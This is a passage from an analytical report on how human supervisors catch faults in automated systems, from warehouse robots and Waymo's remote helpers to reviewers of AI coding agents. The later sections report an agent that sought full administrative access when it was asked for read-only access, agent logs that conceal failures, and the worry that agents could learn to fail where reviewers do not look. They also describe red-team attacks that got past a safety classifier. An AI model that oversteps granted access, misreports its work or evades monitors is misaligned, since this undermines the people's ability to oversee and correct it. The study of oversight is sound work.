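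Tucker and Edmondson make a related distinction between problems and errors. Nurses were well aware of problems, such as a missing drug, because these interrupted their work. An error is a task that someone does wrongly or needlessly, and people don't know about their own errors as they make them. For example, staff had prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before a specialist reviewed her case and found that she shouldn't have one. The researchers saw 166 problems and only 28 errors, but they observed the work from the nurses' point of view, which makes errors harder to see. They conclude that workers can act on problems, but that managers must redesign the work to prevent errors.

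There is still some reason to think operator control would help with silent faults. Operators who maintain a machine handle its parts when it is working as well as when it has jammed, so they learn what it normally looks and sounds like. The nuclear operators' knowledge of their plant helped them look for trouble without waiting for an alarm, and a machine operator could plausibly acquire similar knowledge on a smaller scale. An operator who has learned what precedes a stop must already be noticing things that raise no flag, at least when they later lead to a stop. Noticing a fault that never leads to a stop is a further step.

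Designers can also make machines flag faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. Wilch and colleagues mapped how the people and machines in a process depend on one another to work out which extra alarms and equipment a small demonstration machine needed. In their experiment, the additions reduced the number of uncaught faults and operator interventions. The result is promising but preliminary, since only two people took part, and the method still depends on someone anticipating the fault.

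A factory could test its operators directly by introducing a fault that doesn't stop the machine. For instance, it could shift a hole slightly in the drilling program for a batch of scrap parts, then record whether the operator noticed and how long it took. If it did this on some machines under operator control and others under specialist control, it would learn whether the skill that prevents stoppages also helps operators notice faults that don't cause them.

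## Exception handling in warehouses and by remote helpers

A factory operator can open a machine and look at the part that jammed. When a warehouse robot takes a strange route, the cause may be software that somebody wrote in another city and changed overnight. That cause is harder for the worker who sees the robot to reach, and what she knows is of little use unless it gets to the people who maintain the software.

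### Working around warehouse robots

Most warehouse robots drive and carry, and people do the grasping. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) describes two common types. Autonomous mobile robots resemble motorised carts that follow a worker or relay goods from one worker to the next. Goods-to-person robots, like Amazon's, bring the shelves to people at fixed stations. Both types determine their own routes.

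Pickers, who take the items out, are not mainly exception handlers, because they do a regular part of the job that the robots can't do. But they are often the first to find a missing item or a crushed box. Other workers, such as Amazon's amnesty responders and maintenance engineers, largely handle exceptions. Amazon's "problem solvers" deal with items that have something wrong with them.

Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 warehouses belonging to one American retailer. The warehouses did the same work, but some used robots, some conveyors and some carts that workers pulled by hand. Workers in the robot warehouses reported less say over their tasks, less use of their skills and less support from supervisors and colleagues than workers in the cart warehouses. Their answers were much like those from the conveyor warehouses. Among people who worked directly with robots, those at fixed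 stations reported the least support and the least use of their skills.

The survey measured job quality, not whether anyone noticed faults. But pickers who worked with the robots lost some of what helped factory operators prevent stoppages. An employee who wrote the company's training materials said that pickers needed an hour's training to work with the robots and several weeks to learn the other methods. Pickers no longer had to know where anything was. Someone who knows the building may notice misplaced stock, but a picker who waits for shelves to arrive has much less knowledge to check them against. A picker alone at a station also has fewer chances to learn that a colleague has had the same problem.

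Managers told Kowalski that senior leaders had decided where to put the robots and did little at first to involve the local teams. None of the criteria for choosing sites reflected workers' views. Kowalski's research group set up joint problem-solving committees at eight of the warehouses, chosen at random. These committees might well bring a picker's complaint about a robot to someone who could act on it, but *Unfulfilled* uses them only as a control variable.

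### What Amazon workers do about a faulty tracker

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) report two years of ethnographic research on Amazon's warehouses. Cheon followed three worker-run online communities and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses. She did not observe the work itself, so the evidence is what workers chose to tell her and one another.

The research concerns the system that tracks workers' productivity, mostly by recording when they scan items and how long they take between scans. Workers noticed many faults in it. Scanners logged people out mid-task, and when a conveyor broke down, the system counted the missed targets against the workers who had to wait.

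A worker whose record was wrong had to explain the gap to a manager, who could accept the explanation and clear the record. Some managers did and others didn't, and two workers said it helped to be on good terms with their manager. Clearing a record doesn't change the tracker. Workers described appealing to managers in the building, who could edit the data but presumably couldn't change the software.

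Workers also found ways around faults they could not easily report. A picker who got a badly spread-out route could log out of the scanner and wait five minutes for the system to give the route to someone else. He had recognised a poor route, which might be a sign of a systemic fault in the planning software. But logging out passed the route to a colleague without explaining the problem to whoever maintains the software.

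Another trick could create silent faults. A worker with ten copies of a book would scan one copy ten times and shelve them all in a pile, which made him look very fast. He pointed out that this works as long as you count correctly. If he miscounts, the stock record is wrong, and probably nobody will find out until a picker looks for a book that isn't there.

The pace of the work leaves pickers little time to investigate recurring problems. According to forum posts, the normal rate for a new picker is more than 200 items an hour, or about one every 18 seconds, and the rate in peak season is 420. Pickers may have to explain a gap of a few minutes between scans, so those who stop to work out why something keeps going wrong depend on the manager accepting that as a good reason.

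Amazon has the data for an excellent pooled record. One worker who had helped managers with their figures said the data could show that people picking from a particular aisle were 10% slower. An engineer could use that to find a badly arranged aisle. However, another worker said managers sometimes edited entries to hide hours that would make their own figures look bad. An engineer would need to know about that before relying on the record.

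### Cleaning robots at an airport

In *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) give the clearest account of workers noticing a possible systemic fault. They studied four floor-cleaning robots at an airport over 20 months, through observation, interviews and workshops with 16 janitors. The manufacturer, which they call Northfield Robotics, had lent the robots for free so that it could test early versions of its software in a busy building.

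The janitors knew a lot about how the robots failed. One explained that when people walked past on both sides, a robot would start jerking back and forth and might continue after they had gone. Others said that robots spilled a lot of water when they stopped abruptly. The janitors concluded that the robots were unsuited to crowded places, and the manufacturer's account of the design also suggested that they needed light foot traffic. But airport administrators kept the robots out on the floor during the day, partly to show passengers that the airport was clean and modern.

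Two shift managers went further and suspected that Northfield's remote software updates were causing a robot to leave its usual route. They showed the researchers four places where this had happened. The robot had torn up the corners of some rubber mats, nearly entered a shop, run into a concession stand and narrowly missed a restaurant's bar stools. The managers believed that all four incidents came immediately after an update. They could have been wrong, since nobody appears to have checked the dates against the update log, but their hypothesis was sensible and easy to test.

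They had no reliable way to get it tested. Northfield didn't announce its updates, and its technician visited on days when Antoni, the shift manager with the most training on the robots, was off. Antoni resorted to leaving an unused scrubber on top of a broken robot. If the scrubber had moved when he came back, he knew someone had dealt with the problem. The technician thought the biggest challenge was getting people used to the equipment.

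Northfield put its robots in the airport to find out what was wrong with them, but the janitors, who could have told it, radioed their supervisors about spills instead. The janitors suggested having one person look after the robots full-time, which would at least have put the reports in one place.

Neither Kang and Fox nor the two warehouse studies counted how many faults the staff found or missed. Most research on work with warehouse robots measures pace, autonomy or injury. Kowalski cites one comparison of eight warehouses in which workers depended on robots to set their pace, and another study that found more repetitive-motion injuries at Amazon's robotic sites. These measures give only indirect evidence of whether workers would catch a systemic fault.

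### Helping a machine from a distance

A company can also have people help its machines remotely. When a robot or driverless vehicle can't determine what to do, it sends a question and some video to a remote helper, who answers and moves on to the next request. The helper may see that machine only once.

The best-documented example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote assistants answer specific requests and do not directly control the cars. Some of them work in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides.

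That is one agent for every 43 cars. The company's agents work a total of about 11,800 hours a week, and for each of those hours the cars drive about 340 miles and provide 34 rides. Agents see a car only when it sends a request for help, and they could not watch more than a small part of the driving even if that were their job.

It is harder to find out how often the cars request help. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven companies about their remote helpers. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, replied that specific details of its remote operations were highly sensitive commercial information. Even a published rate would need careful interpretation. A machine may request help less often because it makes fewer mistakes or because it registers less uncertainty about its decisions.

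### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software calculated that it was in the way.

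This was a systemic fault, and people at Waymo found it. The company's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses and identified the behaviour behind it. Waymo began installing new software on 5 November and had updated every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The engineers did much the same job as someone who reads a pooled record, and they had the authority to get the cause changed.

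People outside the company were finding the fault too. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The report showed a car driving around a bus in Atlanta near children who were getting off. In Austin, cameras on school buses filmed vehicles that passed illegally. By 20 November the school district, Austin ISD, had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to its letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Public records don't show whether Waymo's engineers were already investigating when NHTSA began.

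These records don't show that a remote agent noticed the pattern. By itself, this is weak evidence that none did, since Waymo's filing doesn't mention remote agents and "field monitoring" could cover several jobs. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to describe what remote assistance does when a car meets a school bus, and how the company had first learned of each incident.

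The agents were unlikely to notice. To keep 70 people on duty around the clock, Waymo would need about 300 working 40 hours a week. Even if each of the 19 Austin violations had begun with a request for help, which nobody has shown, most agents would have handled none of them. The chance that a particular agent had handled two would be about one in 500. The handlers who each saw a few extra jams had the same problem, but at Waymo more people shared fewer cases.

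In a later incident, a remote agent made the mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

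Here the car flagged the right case, but the human gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is too early to say whether the fault was local, meaning one person made a mistake, or systemic, meaning the prompt or the video would have misled many agents. The agent would struggle to tell which it was, because he may not learn that his answer was wrong.

Waymo's main software change would not obviously have prevented this. The change stopped the cars from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way over staying still, but this car did stay still until it received an answer.

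### Whether the software fix worked

The Austin school district complained in its November letter that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote that it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. But the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB later looked into another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

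FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying it had seen a material improvement. The Austin figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. The district's rate up to 20 November was about 1.5 violations a week. If holidays took up three of the next eight weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight more violations by mid-January, but there were only five. A drop of that size would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

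In November 2026 NHTSA began a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The problem therefore outlasted the fix, but the fix may still have had some effect, because the period after it was longer than the period before and the cars were driving about twice as many miles a week by February as in October. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

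The school district had good evidence of a recurring fault but no power over the cars. In November it demanded that Waymo keep them off the road while children travel to and from school, and it was still asking in January. A remote agent, by contrast, can keep one car waiting by answering correctly, but the rest of the fleet keeps running the same software.

### Learning from the helpers' answers

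A defender of remote help could reply that individual helpers don't need to see the pattern. The company can record every question and answer, and engineers can use them to train the next version of the software. If a thousand helpers each identify a shiny bag as a bag and not a puddle, the robot may eventually recognize such bags without help. The helpers would have corrected a systemic fault together without any of them knowing it existed.

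This reply describes a real advantage over the airport, where much of what the staff knew never reached the manufacturer. A helper's answer reaches the company automatically. The questions are also useful because engineers can count them. If requests about school buses doubled in the week after a software release, engineers would have reason to examine the release, even if the helpers had answered every request correctly.

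The company learns only about cases in which the machine asked for help. Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse picks 10,000 items a day. It asks for help with 200 of them and puts 50 wrong items into boxes without asking. After engineers train it on the helpers' answers, it asks only 100 times a day. Of the 100 items it no longer asks about, it handles 80 correctly and gets 20 wrong. Requests have halved, which looks like progress, but the number of wrong items that nobody checks has risen from 50 to 70 a day.

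The helpers' mistakes also get into the training data. If Waymo had used the answer from 12 January without correcting it, the software would have learned from a picture of a school bus with flashing lights that was labelled as not showing one. A few random errors among thousands of answers may do little harm. Errors that many helpers make for the same reason, such as a poor camera angle, are worse because the answers match and so look reliable.

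Some faults are in the question the remote agent is asked. A yes-or-no prompt about a bus's signals doesn't let the agent add that a child is crossing, or that this is the third such request today. A company could easily add a comment box, but someone would have to read the comments. The fault that Waymo traced to its August release would also be hard to find from answers about individual buses, because the fault was in how the car predicted what other road users would do.

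A company needs evidence from outside the exchange between machine and helper to find the cases in which the machine never requests help. In Austin, cameras on the school buses provided it by filming every car that drove past, whether or not the car had requested help. Waymo and the school district later jointly collected data on the buses' light patterns. In a warehouse, wrong items that customers return provide similar evidence if someone compares them with the robot's record of what it packed.

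## What people catch when they supervise AI agents

When a warehouse robot packs the wrong item, the customer can notice the mistake and return the item. An AI agent's mistake can be harder to find because the agent usually delivers a program, report or answer that looks finished. Whether a supervisor catches the mistake depends partly on what she is shown and who chooses what to show her.

### Approving, deciding and reviewing

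Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default it asked the user to approve every file change and every command. Anthropic chose which actions needed approval, but users could exempt some of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of those who ran the agent from a command line had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

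In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user for permission. The classifier and the agent now determine which cases the user decides.

A company can also make that choice. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes AI customer-service agents at OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company. The agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staff are short. On a busy evening, a doubtful case might stay with the agent because nobody is free to take it.

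Other supervisors review finished work. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers find pull requests waiting in the morning. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which somebody usually reviews before it joins the main code. The reviewer can read every line, so she can see much more than someone who is shown one command at a time. But the agent has already decided what to change, and the company decides which pull requests need a human reviewer.

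People also move between these roles. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* opens three or four agent sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. When the work affects other teams, he goes back to checking the agent's output himself.

### Approving commands one at a time

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they check, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. Researchers have to plant dangerous commands to find out whether users notice them.

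Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

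Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. A developer connected to a live customer database would probably read more carefully. But even a developer who caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate would miss more than half of them.

The results suggest that people would add little as a second line of defence behind the classifier. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. They refused a larger share of the commands that the classifier blocked, perhaps because those looked more obviously dangerous.

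Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge relied on, people watched displays where very little happened. People supervising an agent face constant prompts, nearly all of which deserve the same answer, so their situation is closer to that of the tyre operator facing a stream of alarms.

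Users are much less passive about plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections must come from preference rather than from finding a fault. Even so, a user can compare a plan with what she wanted the task to achieve, whereas she may have no opinion about a single command.

Refusing a command also addresses only that one case. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch. A person who refused the command would have kept the account just as safe, but would not have changed any general tendency of the agent to take more access than it needs.

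### Agents that don't ask

A person who decides escalated cases depends on the agent to recognise when it needs help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this by withholding information that a task requires. The agent discovers the gaps as it works and can use a tool to ask a simulated or real helper questions. With complete information, leading models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to judge when to ask, they solved 4 to 24%.

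The models could do the work and had a way to get the missing facts, but they mostly failed to ask for them at the right time. So most of the tasks would have stayed unsolved even if a helper had answered every question perfectly. In the parcel depot's terms, the models flagged such a small share of the faults that the quality of the handling hardly mattered.

These results date from April 2026, and newer agents may do better. Training also helped a smaller model ask more appropriately, so the weakness can be reduced. But asking more questions is not always better. An agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, and a person who supervises several agents can answer only one at a time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives the example of two coding agents that have both stopped to wait for the same person.

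### Silent defects in finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review an agent's finished work. Its 36 participants, who all knew Python, each did six short tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, and the participant could read, run and edit it and question the agent before handing the function over.

In two of the six tasks the code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the check. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

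One task was to add up members' charges and refunds. The seeded fault left refunds out of the total instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

People readily identified the defects that made a check fail, which is unsurprising because they could not hand over the code until the check passed. But they resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

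The researchers also traced how far each person got:

| What the participant did with a silent defect | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect through that evidence | 11 | 19 |
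| Resolved the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

Hardly any participants accepted the code without extra checks, but many of those checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five tasks, people produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers are supposed to stay aware of automation bias, but these participants knew that the checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects.

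Between rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often but chose better checks. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result is still encouraging because few people who supervise automation ever learn what they missed.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from six people, though, and people caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the extra care wore off, the rate should fall to about 39% rather than 9%, so part of the drop from 50% to 9% is probably chance.

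Skill mattered more clearly. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who caught a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect, but a reviewer with a long queue would struggle to spare even a few more minutes per item.

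The overall catch rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the one about refunds. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, so 39% isn't a reliable estimate for professional code review.

A reviewer who repairs the refund rule does more than fix a single case, as a worker does when returning a fallen box to stock. She corrects a systemic fault in the billing program that would have affected every refund. But if the agent often writes refund rules this way, the same fault will appear in the next program it writes, and somebody else will probably review that one.

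### Following the agent's steps

Supervisors might do better if they could see how the agent reached its result. Many agents provide a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and sometimes screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined whether traces help people find errors. They ran three studies using a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

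In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The researchers then tried different summaries of the trace. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong price.

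For the last study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements. Each participant judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants were right 37 out of 48 times (77%) with the new interface and 35 out of 48 times (73%) with the ordinary trace.

The reported averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain of two correct judgements came from no longer rejecting good answers. With the new interface, people who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

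One likely reason is that both interfaces drew on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the new interface showed a green tick beside it. The parcel depot had the same problem when it used a drifting sensor to check that sensor's own measurements. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but clearer presentation alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

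### How developers supervise agents at work

Developers can often change how the agent works, unlike laboratory participants. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

The developers set limits on the agent before it started, planned the work with it and reviewed what it produced. They rarely watched it run, because their tasks were mostly small and it was easier to wait for the result.

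The developers relied on shortcuts when they reviewed code. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, so they would have missed the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Others skimmed the changes. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when both gave similar answers.

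Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than people could review, which seems fair. Some developers still insisted on reading and approving every line when other people's systems depended on the code. They were stricter about established products than about prototypes.

The interviews also contain the best evidence that people who supervise agents sometimes correct the causes of problems. One developer constantly improved a file of standing instructions that the agent reads before working on the code. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. If an agent keeps using an outdated component, an instruction in such a file could prevent this for everyone who works on that program. These developers resemble the Sheffield operators, who could adjust their own machines.

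How well this works depends on the agent following the instructions, and one developer said the agent sometimes went off on a tangent. Several other developers mostly left the settings alone. One couldn't choose the model because another team had set it up. A developer can change only the instructions, so the model's habits stay the same for everyone else who uses it.

Intervening while the agent works can also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists cases where a person recognises a problem and tries to stop the agent, override it or take over, but does not regain control. In a milder case from the interviews, a developer tried to redirect an agent, but it did not get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

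### Twice the output and no more reversions

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of the software problems that companies relying on agents should have if supervisors miss so much. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that had ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, but the share later reverted (undone after being merged into the main code) did not rise.

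Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same trend in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers were writing about a third as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024.

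He and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence against worrying too much about missed faults. How strong it is depends on what makes a company revert a change:

share reverted = share with a fault × share of those faults that somebody notices × share of noticed faults that people fix by reverting

Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault, people notice half of these, and they revert half of what they notice. The company then reverts 1% of its changes. If 8% of changes have a serious fault but people notice only a quarter of them, the company still reverts 1%. Engineers could also start routinely asking an agent for a quick repair instead of reverting, which would lower the revert rate without improving the code.

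These changes are unlikely to have cancelled out so neatly, though. Many faults come to light because a program crashes or a customer complains, however carefully anyone reviewed the code. A large increase in such faults would very likely have led to more reversions. The researchers also found that in the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature.

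So the flat share is good evidence that obvious faults did not become much more common. It may even mean that much of the earlier human review caught little, or that the automated reviewers caught as much. But it is weak evidence about silent faults, such as a refund rule that nobody tests or a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. He and colleagues say that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

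Even if the share of changes with a silent fault stays constant, the number of faults also grows with output. At 1%, a company that makes 1,000 changes a month adds 10 such faults, and one that makes 3,100 adds 31.

### How far the comparison with industry holds

The evidence from factories and control rooms suggests an argument about agents:

1. In industry, people who receive their work as a queue mostly miss silent faults, and they seldom get causes changed unless their employer gives them the time, information and authority to do so.
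2. Many people who supervise AI agents also receive their work as a queue and lack those things.
3. They will therefore mostly clear the faults in front of them too.

This argument by analogy is only as strong as the similarity between the two kinds of work. The experiments support the part about silent faults. The analogy fits approvers best, since the testers in Anthropic's study refused only about one dangerous command in seven. Reviewers caught 39% of the silent defects in code and between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how they saw the trace. They probably do better than approvers because they can open and examine the work, and in that respect they are more like the nuclear operators than the parcel handler.

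The part about causes has much less direct support. Each of these experiments measured whether a person caught a particular fault in front of her. None gave the same fault to many supervisors on different days and recorded whether anyone connected the cases. The developers' instruction files show that some people respond to recurring faults, but nobody has measured how often.

Recurring faults should in several ways be easier to find in agents than in machines. An agent's log can contain far more than the tyre machine's did, including every command the agent ran, every file it opened and every message it wrote. An engineer can review the session, and sometimes rerun it, to find where it went wrong.

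AI can also search these logs. An engineer at the parcel depot read one record every Friday, but a program could read every session within minutes of its end. Anthropic has used a model to grade sessions for harm, choosing from those its safety system had already flagged. Among the graded sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. Users may choose different modes for different work, so the gap doesn't prove that auto mode is safer. The grading does show that a company can look for patterns across far more sessions than people could read, though this search would have missed faults that raised no flag.

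Once a company finds a fault, one repair can reach every copy of a system. This is a real advantage over a factory, which has to clean each dirty sensor separately. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, attacked Anthropic's classifier and shared some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. However, hired attackers and engineers, not the users who approve commands, found and corrected these faults. A faulty update also spreads just as easily as a repair, as Waymo's August release did.

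Other differences make agents harder to supervise. An incorrect program can run without errors and read convincingly. Bainbridge warned that supervisors will let a wrong decision through if it looks acceptable, and language models are especially good at producing work that looks acceptable.

The cause may also be spread across a long session. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent can fail through a series of decisions that each look reasonable, and that nobody may have been watching when it made the important ones. An engineer can replay such a session without finding one step to blame. The log may also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems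 are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Copies of a model also tend to share its faults. Suppose an agent leaves a fault in 10% of its changes and a second agent reviews them. If the reviewer misses 20% of the faults, 2% of all changes go through with a fault. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses 80% of the faults, 8% do. The developer who trusted two agents because they agreed was justified only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. But a fault that a thousand copies share will recur in much the same form, so it should stand out in a pooled record once anything flags it.

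The amount of work to review has no close parallel in a factory, where a tyre machine runs at the same pace whoever is watching. A developer, by contrast, can start three more agents in a minute. At the company He and colleagues studied, the work to review grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers.

The comparison therefore seems sound for the individual supervisor, who is often in the same position as an exception handler or a worse one. But it makes her company's position look worse than it is, because the company has better records and better ways to search them than any of the factories had. Buncefield also had a defect log, though, so keeping records doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them.

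### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

The experiments measured people over an hour or two. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the longer-term effects are worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand over their work to agents get less practice at it, so they gradually lose the skills they need to judge the result. Those who start out with agents may never acquire these skills. Constant approvals also wear down people's attention.

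They also describe how this could affect the agents, since developers often train models on human approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which encourage supervisors to look less closely. An agent that could predict which failures people overlook might even learn to fail in those ways. This mechanism is plausible, but so far the argument is mostly a warning.

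The evidence on the effects on people is mixed. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test shows how quickly attention can fade, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of AI agents resolved silent defects no better or worse than others, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. Programming skill did make a difference, so if agents erode that skill, supervision should get worse later. One person the researchers interviewed said their coding was "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

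However, the participants in that experiment improved considerably between the first round and the second, after seeing their results. People can evidently learn from supervising an agent when they find out what they missed. "Oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is more plausible for jobs in which nobody ever tells supervisors how they did, as is true of most of the jobs described here.

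Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that search engine users evaluate a page, whereas people supervising an agent have to authorise actions within a long and changing plan, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Users do adapt, but the ones who wrote rules to let commands through were adapting to the interruptions. They had little opportunity to learn which approvals had been mistakes.

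Better explanations and logs may not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues consider them necessary but point out that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust an agent more merely because it offers one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study supports this point. A carefully designed interface made people faster and more confident but did not help them find more errors.

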